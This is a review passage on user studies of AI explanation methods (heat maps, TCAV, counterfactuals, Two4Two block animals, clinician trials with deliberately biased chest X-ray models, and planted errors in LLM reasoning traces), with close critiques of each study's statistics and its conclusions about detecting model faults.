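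The third kind of explanation in the 2022 study ranks the training pictures by how much they influenced a prediction. When a faulty model classifies a tagged X-ray, the most influential training pictures tend to have tags too, which a user might notice. In a similar test in the 2020 study, 91% of the most influential pictures had the planted background.

This method can also give false reassurance. People often check such a ranking by counting how many of the top pictures belong to the same class as the test picture. Every tagged training picture belongs to one class, so when the model relies on the tag, the count goes up for test pictures of that class and the fault makes the explanation look better.

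Adebayo and colleagues advise users to apply this method to pictures that contain the suspected signal. An example in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) suggests that this isn't always necessary. The researchers added a red patch to training pictures of sheep, and the resulting model mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow. A heat map of that picture couldn't reveal the patch. But the training pictures that most influenced the mistake were sheep with the patch, and another map of one of those pictures highlighted it. Users with access to the training data can therefore find a signal that is missing from the picture the model got wrong.

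### Information that people cannot see

Even a heat map of a picture without the signal may contain traces of the fault. In a reply to the 2022 study, Cardozo and colleagues also replaced the user with a program. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds using explanations from 70 models of each, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each.

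The signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. On 3dshapes, one of the two image sets, the classifier identified the faulty models from their Integrated Gradients maps 98.7% to 100% of the time. It did almost as well in the hardest case, where the picture had no signal and showed a shape that had never appeared with the signal in training. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would help a person. On dSprites, the other set, accuracy in the hardest case was only 59 to 69%.

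These results show that the heat maps contain information about the fault, but not that anyone could use it to find an unknown fault. The classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labeled faulty or sound, and all the faulty ones had the same planted signal. It may also have learned to detect a side effect of training on altered pictures that is largely unrelated to the signal. To build such a detector, an engineer with one suspicious model would have to guess the signal and train dozens of models with and without it. Once she had guessed the signal, she could test for it directly by pasting it onto some pictures and checking whether the predictions changed.

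### Warning people about spurious signals

To see what people could do, Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. As in 2020, they rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. The researchers assigned them at random to one of two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. This time some participants saw predictions without explanations. These are the median ratings:

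| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning, and that only TCAV worked with one. They count a method as working if it leads participants to reject the faulty model. A rating of 3 from a quality tester gives little protection against a faulty product, and the only median below the middle of the scale was the 2 from warned participants who used TCAV.

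But the paper also uses a milder test, in which an effective explanation should make people less likely to recommend a faulty model. Among participants who had no warning of what to look for, those who saw predictions alone rated the faulty model 4, and all three groups with explanations rated it 3. The differences were statistically significant. Participants shown influential training pictures also rated the sound model 3, so they were just less enthusiastic in general. Those shown SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the sound model one point higher than the faulty one.

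With the warning, TCAV users' median rating of the faulty model fell from 3 to 2, the result the paper emphasises, but their median rating of the sound model also fell, from 4 to 3. The difference between the two stayed at one point, so by this measure the warning made people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart. For SmoothGrad, the warning changed neither median.

Medians on a five-point scale are crude because a few people changing their minds can move the median by a whole point, and a real improvement can leave it unchanged. The warned participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty model higher than the sound one, which is hard to explain except by noise or a difference in the predictions they happened to see.

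SmoothGrad users also gave lower ratings in the earlier study, where their median for the model with the spurious backgrounds was 2. Those participants had more experience with machine learning, and a heat map that highlights a whole canyon may be easier to interpret than one that highlights a small mark. They had also seen models that got nearly every breed wrong, which may have affected how they used the scale.

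The 2022 study also asked participants for their reasons, but the paper reports only the ratings, so we don't know how many could have said what was wrong with the faulty model.

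## Biased classifiers of abstract animals

Knowing the breeds helped people judge the dog classifiers, but prior knowledge can also distract them. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) mentions an earlier study of image classifiers in which some participants began to reason about particular pieces of horse-riding equipment. Schuessler's dissertation, *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision* (under the spelling Schüßler), reports that a later attempt to test explanations on photographs of faces had a similar problem.

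For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) invented two animals so that nobody could know them in advance. They trained a network to tell the animals apart and planted a colour bias in it. They then compared two elaborate kinds of explanation with a plain display of the network's outputs.

### Two animals made of blocks

The program Two4Two draws the animals, which are called Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four in a row for the spine and two at each end for the legs. One pair of legs always extends outwards. The other pair slides along the spine, towards the middle of the body in a Peeky and away from it in a Stretchy.

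On a scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have a leg position of at most 0.52 and Stretchies of at least 0.48. An animal with a leg position between 0.48 and 0.52 is equally likely to be either.

Sixt and colleagues introduced the colour bias in this narrow band, where Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. Outside the band, the colours gradually evened out, so colour helps a network classify an animal only when its legs are ambiguous.

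They reversed this pattern for block shape. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, but shape was random when the legs were ambiguous, so it added no information beyond the legs. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the kind of animal.

To measure what the network relied on, the researchers used Two4Two to redraw animals with one attribute changed and counted how often the prediction flipped. They also fitted a straight line to the changes in the network's output. The line's R² is near 1 if changing the attribute in one direction reliably moves the output in one direction, and near 0 if the effect is inconsistent.

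| Attribute changed | Predictions flipped | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

The researchers counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. Changing the shape flipped predictions about as often as bending the animal did, so shape counts as relevant only because its effect has a consistent direction. The background isn't strictly irrelevant either, since changing it flipped about one prediction in 38.

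### A sorted grid and two explanations

Each participant saw one of three displays, all with 50 images and all about the same network.

The plain display was a grid of ordinary pictures of the animals, with ten rows and five columns, sorted by the network's output from "very certain" of one animal through "unsure" to "very certain" of the other. Sixt and colleagues call this a baseline explanation, but it contains only inputs and outputs, so the people who saw it were in effect a no-explanation group. They had more help than most such groups because the sorting makes patterns easier to see.

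Another group saw counterfactuals in the same layout. Each row showed a single animal, redrawn so that the network's output moved step by step from one end of the scale to the other. The pictures came from an invertible network, which can run backwards as well as forwards:

1. The network φ turns a picture x into a list of numbers, z = φ(x).
2. A simple classifier computes the output f(x) = wᵀz + b, where w holds the weight of each number and b is a constant.
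3. Adding αw to z changes the output by exactly αwᵀw, so the researchers can choose α to get the output they want.
4. Running the network backwards turns the new numbers into a picture, φ⁻¹(z + αw).

The network that classifies the animals therefore also draws the counterfactuals, with no separate generator like the one in the Space Invaders study.

The remaining group saw concepts that software had found automatically. The software split the activity in a middle layer of the network into ten components, and the researchers kept the five that correlated best with the output. These correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34, so even the best components carried little information about the network's decisions. Participants saw example images for each component, with the corresponding regions highlighted.

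### The task and the results

Participants said whether each of five attributes was relevant or irrelevant to the system, and explained why. Guessing would give 50% correct answers, and calling every attribute relevant would give 60%.

Sixt and colleagues chose this task instead of asking whether the model was fit for deployment because some participants in their pilot studies called a model fit even though they knew it was biased. Schüßler reports that they thought it "good enough", which is not an absurd view of a network with 96.7% accuracy. A favourable deployment rating, such as those in the dog-breed studies, therefore doesn't show that the person missed the fault.

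The researchers registered their predictions and main statistical tests before collecting any data. They expected counterfactuals to work better than the grid and concepts to work worse. The participants were online workers with academic degrees. They watched three tutorial videos, took comprehension tests and earned a bonus of 40 pence per correct answer. The analysis included 192 of the 240 who finished.

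| Correct answers | Sorted grid (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Only the prediction about concepts held up. The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid could easily be due to chance (p = 0.441). Counterfactuals helped more people find the hidden colour bias and led more people to blame the background. Both differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though the researchers had not registered these comparisons in advance.

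People with counterfactuals answered "relevant" for 91% of the relevant attributes and 25% of the irrelevant ones, compared with 79% and 17% for people with the grid. Sensitivity (d′) was about 2.0 with counterfactuals and 1.8 with the grid, so most of the improvement in finding biases came with more false alarms.

The way the researchers excluded people is one reason to doubt that counterfactuals had even a small advantage. They screened out 145 respondents automatically, for reasons such as failing a comprehension test twice, and replaced them. Two annotators then read the written answers of the 240 who finished and removed 48 for copied text or serious misunderstandings: 9 of the 80 people with the grid, 18 of the 80 with counterfactuals and 21 of the 80 with concepts. If a confusing display causes misunderstandings, removing the people who misunderstood makes it look better than it is.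 If the excluded people had been counted and had answered at chance, the grid and counterfactual groups would both have averaged about 77%.

The grid's own results also varied between studies. In a preliminary study of 50 people, 43 of whom the researchers analysed, overall accuracy with the grid was 73.4%, and 74% recognised that shape mattered. In the main study, those figures were 80.8% and 93%. The difference between the grid's results in the two studies was twice the difference between the grid and the counterfactuals.

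### Expecting a bias to hold in every image

The written answers help explain why so many people with the grid missed the colour bias. Many participants expected a relevant attribute to show up in every image. One noted blue animals of both kinds and reasoned that "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Sixt and colleagues call this deterministic reasoning, and most people who used it missed the bias.

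The reasoning fails because the network uses colour as one piece of evidence among several. A red animal that clearly has a Peeky's legs is still a Peeky, and the grid contained many such animals. Participants who thought in terms of tendencies did better. One wrote that Peekies were more likely to be blue and added, "This is not always true".

Counterfactuals suit all-or-nothing reasoning much better. Each row changes one animal, and its colour shifts with the model's output, whatever colour it was at first. A user who accepts a pattern only if it appears every time can therefore find this one in row after row.

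Unfortunately, the background also shifted slightly. The researchers trained another network to measure the attributes in the counterfactuals. On scales from about 0 to 1, leg position changed by an average of 0.66 within a row, block shape by 0.62, animal colour by 0.44 and background by 0.045. Some participants noticed even the small change in background. One wrote, "The background color changes in every case", applying the same rule that worked for the animal's colour.

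Of the people who saw counterfactuals, 29 wrote that the background didn't change. Another 21 noticed a change. Of these, 9 dismissed it as too subtle to matter and 12 concluded that the background was relevant. Those 12 people gave nearly all of the group's 13 wrong answers about the background.

The change these people saw was real. Schüßler argues that every pixel matters at least marginally to such a network, so an accurate counterfactual will alter features that hardly matter. People in the Space Invaders study found a defect using mostly unfaithful pictures, whereas the explanation here misled people even though it reflected the network quite closely. They needed some indication of how large a change has to be before it matters.

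One possible remedy is to let users keep an attribute, such as the background, fixed. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues gave some of their 64 participants this kind of control over counterfactuals for a different classifier. Those participants understood the classifier no better than the others and reported more frustration.

Another approach is to show what doesn't matter to the classifier. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, generated pictures of shoes in which everything unimportant to a classifier changed as much as possible while its decision stayed the same. Among 131 participants, those who saw these pictures predicted the classifier's decisions better than those who saw no explanations or only counterfactuals. They were not significantly better at identifying which features were relevant. People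 without explanations already did well at that, perhaps because they knew how a sneaker differs from an ankle boot.

All-or-nothing expectations caused even more problems in the concepts group. Across the study, 38 people expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently. One participant expected only the legs and the nearest part of the spine to be marked, but found that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Colour and shape can't be highlighted separately because they occupy the same pixels.

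This explains why people missed relevant attributes, but the group was also wrong about the irrelevant ones, and 81% thought the background mattered. The highlights come from a layer that divides the picture into only an eight-by-eight grid, so they may have extended past the animal into the background.

### Why a sorted grid did so well

Schüßler concludes that example images are more than a baseline and recommends using them whenever possible. They work with any classifier, whereas these counterfactuals require a special kind of network. In his review of user studies on image classifiers, more sophisticated explanations seldom beat example images. For instance, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), participants correctly predicted the output of a classifier of real photographs 64.8% of the time with explanations built from eight named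 concepts and 60.0% of the time with example images. The difference is small given how widely individual scores varied.

But the design of the Two4Two study favoured the grid. A grid shows which attributes correlate with the network's output, not which ones the network uses, and in this study those were the same attributes. Legs, colour and shape differed between the two animals in the data, and the network used all three. Background and posture did not differ, and the network did not use them consistently. Someone could therefore have answered all five questions correctly from labelled pictures of Peekies and Stretchies, without learning anything about the network.

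If the network had ignored the shape of the blocks, the columns at the ends of the grid would have looked much the same, because clear Peekies would still have been mostly cubic. Many people would probably then have reported a shape bias that didn't exist. Counterfactuals should do better, because they would probably leave the shape unchanged. The study didn't test this case, where the grid should be weakest, because every attribute that differed between the animals also affected the network's decisions.

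The results for colour and shape fit this concern. The network relied more on colour, but people with the grid found shape, the more visible pattern in the data, far more often (93% against 59%).

More pictures may not solve the problem. In the original Two4Two paper, 30 people looked at a grid of 150 images from a somewhat different biased data set, and 43% found the colour bias.

### What block animals leave out

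Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that performs poorly on Two4Two would probably also perform poorly on photographs in which features overlap. That is reasonable for highlighting, which can't separate colour from shape in either case, but less certain for concepts in general. A photograph of a zebra has stripes, grass and hooves for a program to pick out, while the animals in Two4Two all consist of the same eight plain blocks.

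Good results may not carry over to photographs either, because a photograph has many attributes that could change slightly in a counterfactual, and users would not have a list of five to consider.

Because the animals were invented, the study also left out a part of debugging that depends on prior knowledge. A radiologist knows that a hospital tag has nothing to do with bone age, so she can recognise a model's use of it as a fault. Participants could report that colour mattered to the network, but they had no basis for judging whether colour should matter in identifying a Peeky.

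Even a correct answer about colour was an incomplete diagnosis, because people could give it without knowing that colour counted mainly when the legs were ambiguous. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a task where people had no prior knowledge to draw on. Its 200 participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs, with highlights marking the part of each graph that the AI supposedly used. Even when the highlights were completely accurate, only some people predicted much better than chance, and some of those who did described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using.

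## Clinicians advised by deliberately biased models

A doctor reading a chest X-ray knows which parts of the image matter for pneumonia, unlike the people who studied the block animals. If a heat map highlights the collarbones instead of the lungs, she has good reason to distrust the model. Regulators have counted on doctors to catch such errors. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

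Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, December 2023). They sent an online survey to hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and 457 took part. The survey gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be the cause.

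### Three planted biases

The first two cases came without AI advice and served as a baseline. In the next six, an AI model scored each of the three diseases from 0 to 100. Three of these cases used a standard model and three a biased one, and participants did not know which they were seeing. The last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 people to see heat maps with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

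Each participant encountered one of three biases. trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the study's registry entry, describes them:

| Disease | When the biased model always gave a high score |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient had a body mass index of 30 or more |
| COPD | The researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray |

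The scores for the other two diseases still came from the standard model.

The heat maps were made with a method called Grad-CAM, and participants saw one whenever a score was above 50. For the age bias, the researchers took a network they had trained to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. In the published example, the map highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, because bone density is a sign of age. For the heart-failure bias, the map highlighted body fat, as co-author Michael Sjoding explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). In both cases, the highlighted tissue was an accurate clue to the planted bias for any participant who took the map seriously.

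Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these maps obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

### What the heat maps recovered

Without AI advice, participants were right 73.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3 to 77.8). The table shows how much each kind of advice changed their accuracy from this baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

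| Advice | Scores only | Scores with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Participants would have done better with no AI than with the biased model. They mostly erred by diagnosing diseases the patient didn't have, which makes sense because each bias could only raise a score.

Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The paper concludes that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but the interval does not rule out a useful benefit, since at its upper end the maps would have recovered almost two thirds of the loss.

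The heat maps added 2.3 points with the biased model and 1.5 with the standard one, a difference of 0.8 points. If participants had used the maps to recognise bad advice, the difference should have been much larger.

The 11.3-point drop in accuracy may also understate the effect of the bias. The registry entry defines accuracy as the share of correct answers across all three diseases, and the biased model was wrong about only one. If the researchers scored the biased cases this way, accuracy on that disease must have fallen much further.

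### Not seeing the fault, or not acting on it

Two failures could explain why the heat maps helped so little. Participants might not have noticed that the maps highlighted bone or fat, perhaps because they hardly looked at the maps. Or they might have noticed but followed the score anyway, assuming the network had found something they could not see.

Many participants had little reason to suspect the models. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% did not know that AI models can be systematically biased by patient demographics, and only 31.6% had used clinical decision-support tools before.

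The study's registered outcomes don't distinguish between these failures. They record whether participants identified the disease and chose the right treatment, but not whether a participant could say what the map highlighted, let alone that the model treated old age as a sign of pneumonia. Accuracy in this study therefore measures reliance on the advice and provides little evidence about whether anyone diagnosed the model. A participant could have recognised the bias and still chosen pneumonia because of the patient's symptoms, or could have ignored the AI and scored well.

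The design also gave people little chance to work out what was wrong. They saw only three biased cases and three standard ones, and two of the three scores in each biased case were sound. A stronger form of this mixing made it impossible to get to know the colour-blind systems.

Researchers can investigate the first failure by recording where people look. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* points out that whether someone adopts an AI's advice doesn't reveal whether she went back to the image to check it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eyes as they received safe and unsafe recommendations. According to a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the physicians paid no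 more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. This doesn't prove that they missed anything, because a glance may be enough to see that a map is in the wrong place.

### Text and heat maps when the advice is wrong

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared heat maps with written explanations. They knew which advice was wrong because three radiologists had checked it, but they did not plant a defect. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

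Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI model suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and 70% of the suggestions were correct. Twenty suggestions came with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. Participants believed they were using four different models, but the same classifier produced all the suggestions. The component that wrote the explanations was trained on sentences from real radiology reports.

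The radiologists also rated, from 1 to 7, how much of the clinical information in each explanation was correct. This rating did not measure whether the explanation was faithful.

Accuracy averaged over all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants with written explanations were right 6.2 percentage points less often than those with heat maps, and 7.3 points less often than those with both. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants did 6.6 points better with written explanations than with heat maps. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Written explanations seem mainly to have made participants more willing to agree with the AI, whether or not its advice was right.

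Explanations did the most harm when they were good but the AI's advice was wrong. In these cases, people with written explanations were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than people with no explanation. For example, a correct description of a shadow on the lung can make the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

In the study by Kayser and colleagues, poor heat maps sometimes worked as a warning, as Jabbour's team had hoped theirs would. When participants correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated the heat map as more useful the less correct it was. The results may differ partly because Kayser's team asked participants after every X-ray how much the explanation had helped them decide whether the AI was right or wrong, which encourages people to check the advice. The team also promised double pay to the most accurate fifth of participants.

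The paper recommends combining text with heat maps, but the benefit depends on whether the explanation is good when the advice is right and poor when it is wrong, which the user can't see. When explanation and advice matched in this way, the combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation (4.3 in another passage), and the gain remained significant after a correction for multiple tests that eliminated some of the other effects. When they did not match, accuracy fell by 3.9 points with the combination (p = 0.06) and by 4.9 with heat maps alone.

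The overall result might be better in ordinary use. Wrong advice tended to come with worse explanations, which is helpful. But the researchers chose X-rays to spread explanation quality as evenly as possible, so their sample probably contained more misleading combinations of advice and explanation than a hospital would see.

Participants' preferences poorly predicted what helped them. On average, they ranked the model with written explanations first and the one with heat maps last. They also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate.

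### Fifty-one studies of medical images

The review by Ud Din and colleagues covers 51 studies in which users evaluated explanations of AI models for medical images. It includes neither of the two experiments above, so it provides separate evidence. In 37 of the studies, the explanations were heat maps or other feature attributions. The table counts only studies that measured the outcome directly.

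| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust in the model | 33 | 24 |
| Medical decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

Most studies found that explanations increased trust, but very few checked whether people still trusted the model when it was wrong. Two of the six safety studies found that explanations made things worse or failed badly. In one, ten clinicians agreed with the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases it had misclassified. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

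The review gives a more optimistic assessment of explanations based on examples, such as counterfactuals and similar past cases. Both studies with a positive safety result used this approach. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar cases instead of a heat map. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that clinicians have to think when they compare alternatives but can look at a heat map passively.

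That is plausible, but the two studies had only 10 and 16 participants. The review's largest study of example-based explanations, by Mertes and colleagues, had 118 participants, who trusted counterfactuals more than heat maps and were more satisfied with them. Those participants were not medical experts, although the review counts them among its 861 clinicians. More trust is also not obviously an improvement if the model might be biased.

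### Whether expertise protects people

The participants in Jabbour's study decide how to treat patients, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might understand the heat maps better. Radiologists are the obvious candidates because they look at such images every day.

So far, the evidence that specialists do better is weak. The review describes an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical information made them less reliant on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so the result doesn't depend on the quality of any particular heat-map method.

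In a study by Jin and colleagues (2024), which the review also rates highly, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heat map explaining the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes they made after seeing the heat map were wrong.

Knowing the breeds protected people in the dog studies, but clinicians often don't know the right answer. Jabbour's participants were wrong in about a quarter of cases without AI, so a clinician who disagreed with a high pneumonia score had reason to doubt her own judgement as well as the score.

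Finding the fault from a heat map also takes knowledge of how models fail. Every hospital physician knows that pneumonia affects the lungs, but to infer from highlighted vertebrae that the model is diagnosing pneumonia from old age, she has to know that a network can estimate age from bones and might use it as a shortcut. Medical training doesn't necessarily teach this, and a radiologist might not know it either. None of these studies gave the same biased model to specialists and non-specialists, or to people with and without training in how such models fail, so the value of either kind of expertise remains largely unmeasured.

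Another approach is to withhold doubtful advice so that clinicians don't have to recognise it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on the treatment decisions of 259 clinicians. Withholding some predictions reduced the harm from over-reliance overall but increased false negatives. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and added some deliberate errors to make the filter more realistic. A hospital doesn't have the true diagnoses when it needs the advice, and a filter based on the model's own confidence would probably let through the predictions of a model that gives every patient over 80 a high score for pneumonia.

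## Errors planted in a language model's written reasoning

A heat map only marks a place in a picture, so the clinicians had to work out why highlighted vertebrae were a bad sign. A reasoning trace states its steps in words, so a reader can in principle point to the sentence that contains the mistake. Researchers can test this by inserting one error into a correct trace and asking people to find it.

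Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, did this with traces from OpenAI's GPT-5. They wanted to know whether the layout of the reasoning matters, so they had the model solve each problem in six formats:

- **Direct answer:** the prompt doesn't ask for any reasoning.
- **Plain step-by-step:** the prompt adds "let's think step by step".
- **Majority vote:** the model makes several separate attempts, and the commonest answer wins.
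- **Plan-and-solve:** the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- **Least-to-most:** the model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
- **Buffer of thoughts:** the model retrieves a general template for that type of problem and fills in the details.

The problems were school arithmetic, logic and symbol-manipulation puzzles, and questions that require combining several facts. Lim and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5 got right in all six formats, so that differences in answer quality would not affect how participants compared the formats.

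### One mistake in each trace

For the error-finding task, the researchers planted one mistake in each of 42 traces and checked every one by hand. Some mistakes were incorrect calculations, and the rest were incorrect premises, meaning statements that contradict the problem or an earlier step.

A worked example from the study's prompts can illustrate both kinds of error. Michael has 58 golf balls, loses 23 on Tuesday and 2 more on Wednesday, and the question is how many he has left. A correct trace has the steps 58 − 23 = 35 and 35 − 2 = 33. Changing the first step to 58 − 23 = 37 would plant an incorrect calculation, and changing the second to "he lost 3 more on Wednesday" would plant an incorrect premise.

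Fifty people, recruited in university classes, completed the study. For this task, each saw one problem in all six formats, in random order, with some of the traces altered. They chose the step they thought contained an error, "no error" or "I cannot determine". If they chose a step, they also identified the kind of error. At the end, they picked the format they found most helpful overall, except for five who saw no difference.

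| Format | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms on correct traces | Right step, among those who chose a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Plain step-by-step | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Majority vote | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
| Plan-and-solve | 13 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Least-to-most | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
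| Buffer of thoughts | 7 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but are better at checking plain step-by-step reasoning. The counts in the paper's appendix support only part of this conclusion.

The difference in false alarms between plan-and-solve and plain reasoning is three judgments. An ordinary two-by-two test gives a p-value of about 0.42, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, although a person who chooses that answer has not claimed that anything is wrong.

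The difference in how often readers located the error is much larger, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.004. But readers saw only six altered plan-and-solve traces, with about four readers for each, so two or three awkwardly placed mistakes could account for all nine misses. For instance, a wrong number in a plan may appear again when the model carries out the plan, and a reader who points to the second appearance gets no credit.

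The results for least-to-most and buffer of thoughts are also harder to compare with those for the other four formats, because they come from a different mixture of problems. The researchers planted errors in the factual questions only in these two formats, since the others did not allow a clean edit. People who got a factual question therefore saw only correct traces in the other four formats.

People noticed errors about equally well in every format, although the paper also credits plain reasoning with better error detection. They flagged between 92% and 96% of the altered traces, with plain reasoning at the bottom of that range (22 of 24). If the formats differ, it is in how easily people can locate the mistake.

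These high rates are partly due to the study's design. By the third or fourth version of the same problem, a participant could probably work out the answer and notice which trace departed from it. The traces were also short, averaging about four steps, and participants knew from the question that there might be an error.

### Naming the kind of error

Locating a mistake is only detection. The follow-up question, about the kind of error, is a little closer to diagnosis, and people did badly on it. When they had chosen the right step, they named the right kind of error in 43 of 109 cases (39%). With plan-and-solve, they did so in none of 12 attempts.

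The participants did only somewhat better than random guessing among the six options, which would have been right 17% of the time for a calculation error and 33% for a false premise, because two of the options counted as "premise". This is partly because the categories overlap. For example, "58 − 23 = 37" is a miscalculation in the step where it appears and a false assumption in every later step that uses 37.

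### Whether people knew which format helped them

The gap between preference and performance is also narrower than the paper suggests, since plan-and-solve beat plain reasoning as the overall favourite by two votes out of 50.

People answered more specific questions quite sensibly. When asked which format made it easiest to detect wrong steps, 16 chose plain reasoning, more than chose any other format, and plain reasoning had the lowest false-alarm rate. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 chose least-to-most and 10 chose plain reasoning, the two formats in which people located the most errors. Participants in the Space Invaders and chest X-ray studies were much worse at judging what had helped them.

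Lim and colleagues also warn that readers place high trust in the preferred formats and have little willingness to check them. But plan-and-solve averaged 2.64 on a scale from 1 ("I would definitely verify it") to 5 ("I would not verify it"), so readers still leaned towards checking. People performed best with plain reasoning and were also most willing to rely on it, rating it 4.04 out of 5.

### Longer traces

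Four steps is very short for a current reasoning model. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) used traces that often run to more than 100 steps. The models had made enough errors of their own that none needed to be planted.

Nine experienced users first received a trace containing errors and described how they searched it. One began by asking whether the plan was reasonable. Another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for errors where the model kept repeating itself. Several complained that the trace was too long and had no summary. Four said they couldn't connect conclusions to their premises, which is difficult when a model revises something it wrote much earlier.

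Chen and colleagues then built a tool, ReasonDiag, that searches the trace for the user:

1. A language model splits the trace into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on.
2. A fact-checking program looks up factual claims on the web.
3. Another program translates the reasoning into formal logic and checks whether each conclusion follows from its premises.
4. The interface marks suspicious steps in red and draws arcs from each one to the later steps that depend on it.

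The researchers tested the error detector on 13 traces, in which annotators had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, the detector caught 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt caught 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed errors because a person can dismiss a false alarm. About 44% of the false alarms arose because the detector wrongly flagged an early step and then flagged later ones that depended on it.

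Sixteen people used the tool on two faulty traces. On average, they rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.06 for diagnosing errors. The paper concludes that the tool works better than reading the plain text, but nobody read the plain text for comparison, and the study collected ratings rather than counting correct diagnoses. Because both traces had errors, the study also can't show how often the detector's many false alarms lead people to see errors in a sound trace.

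### Summaries and tidy explanations

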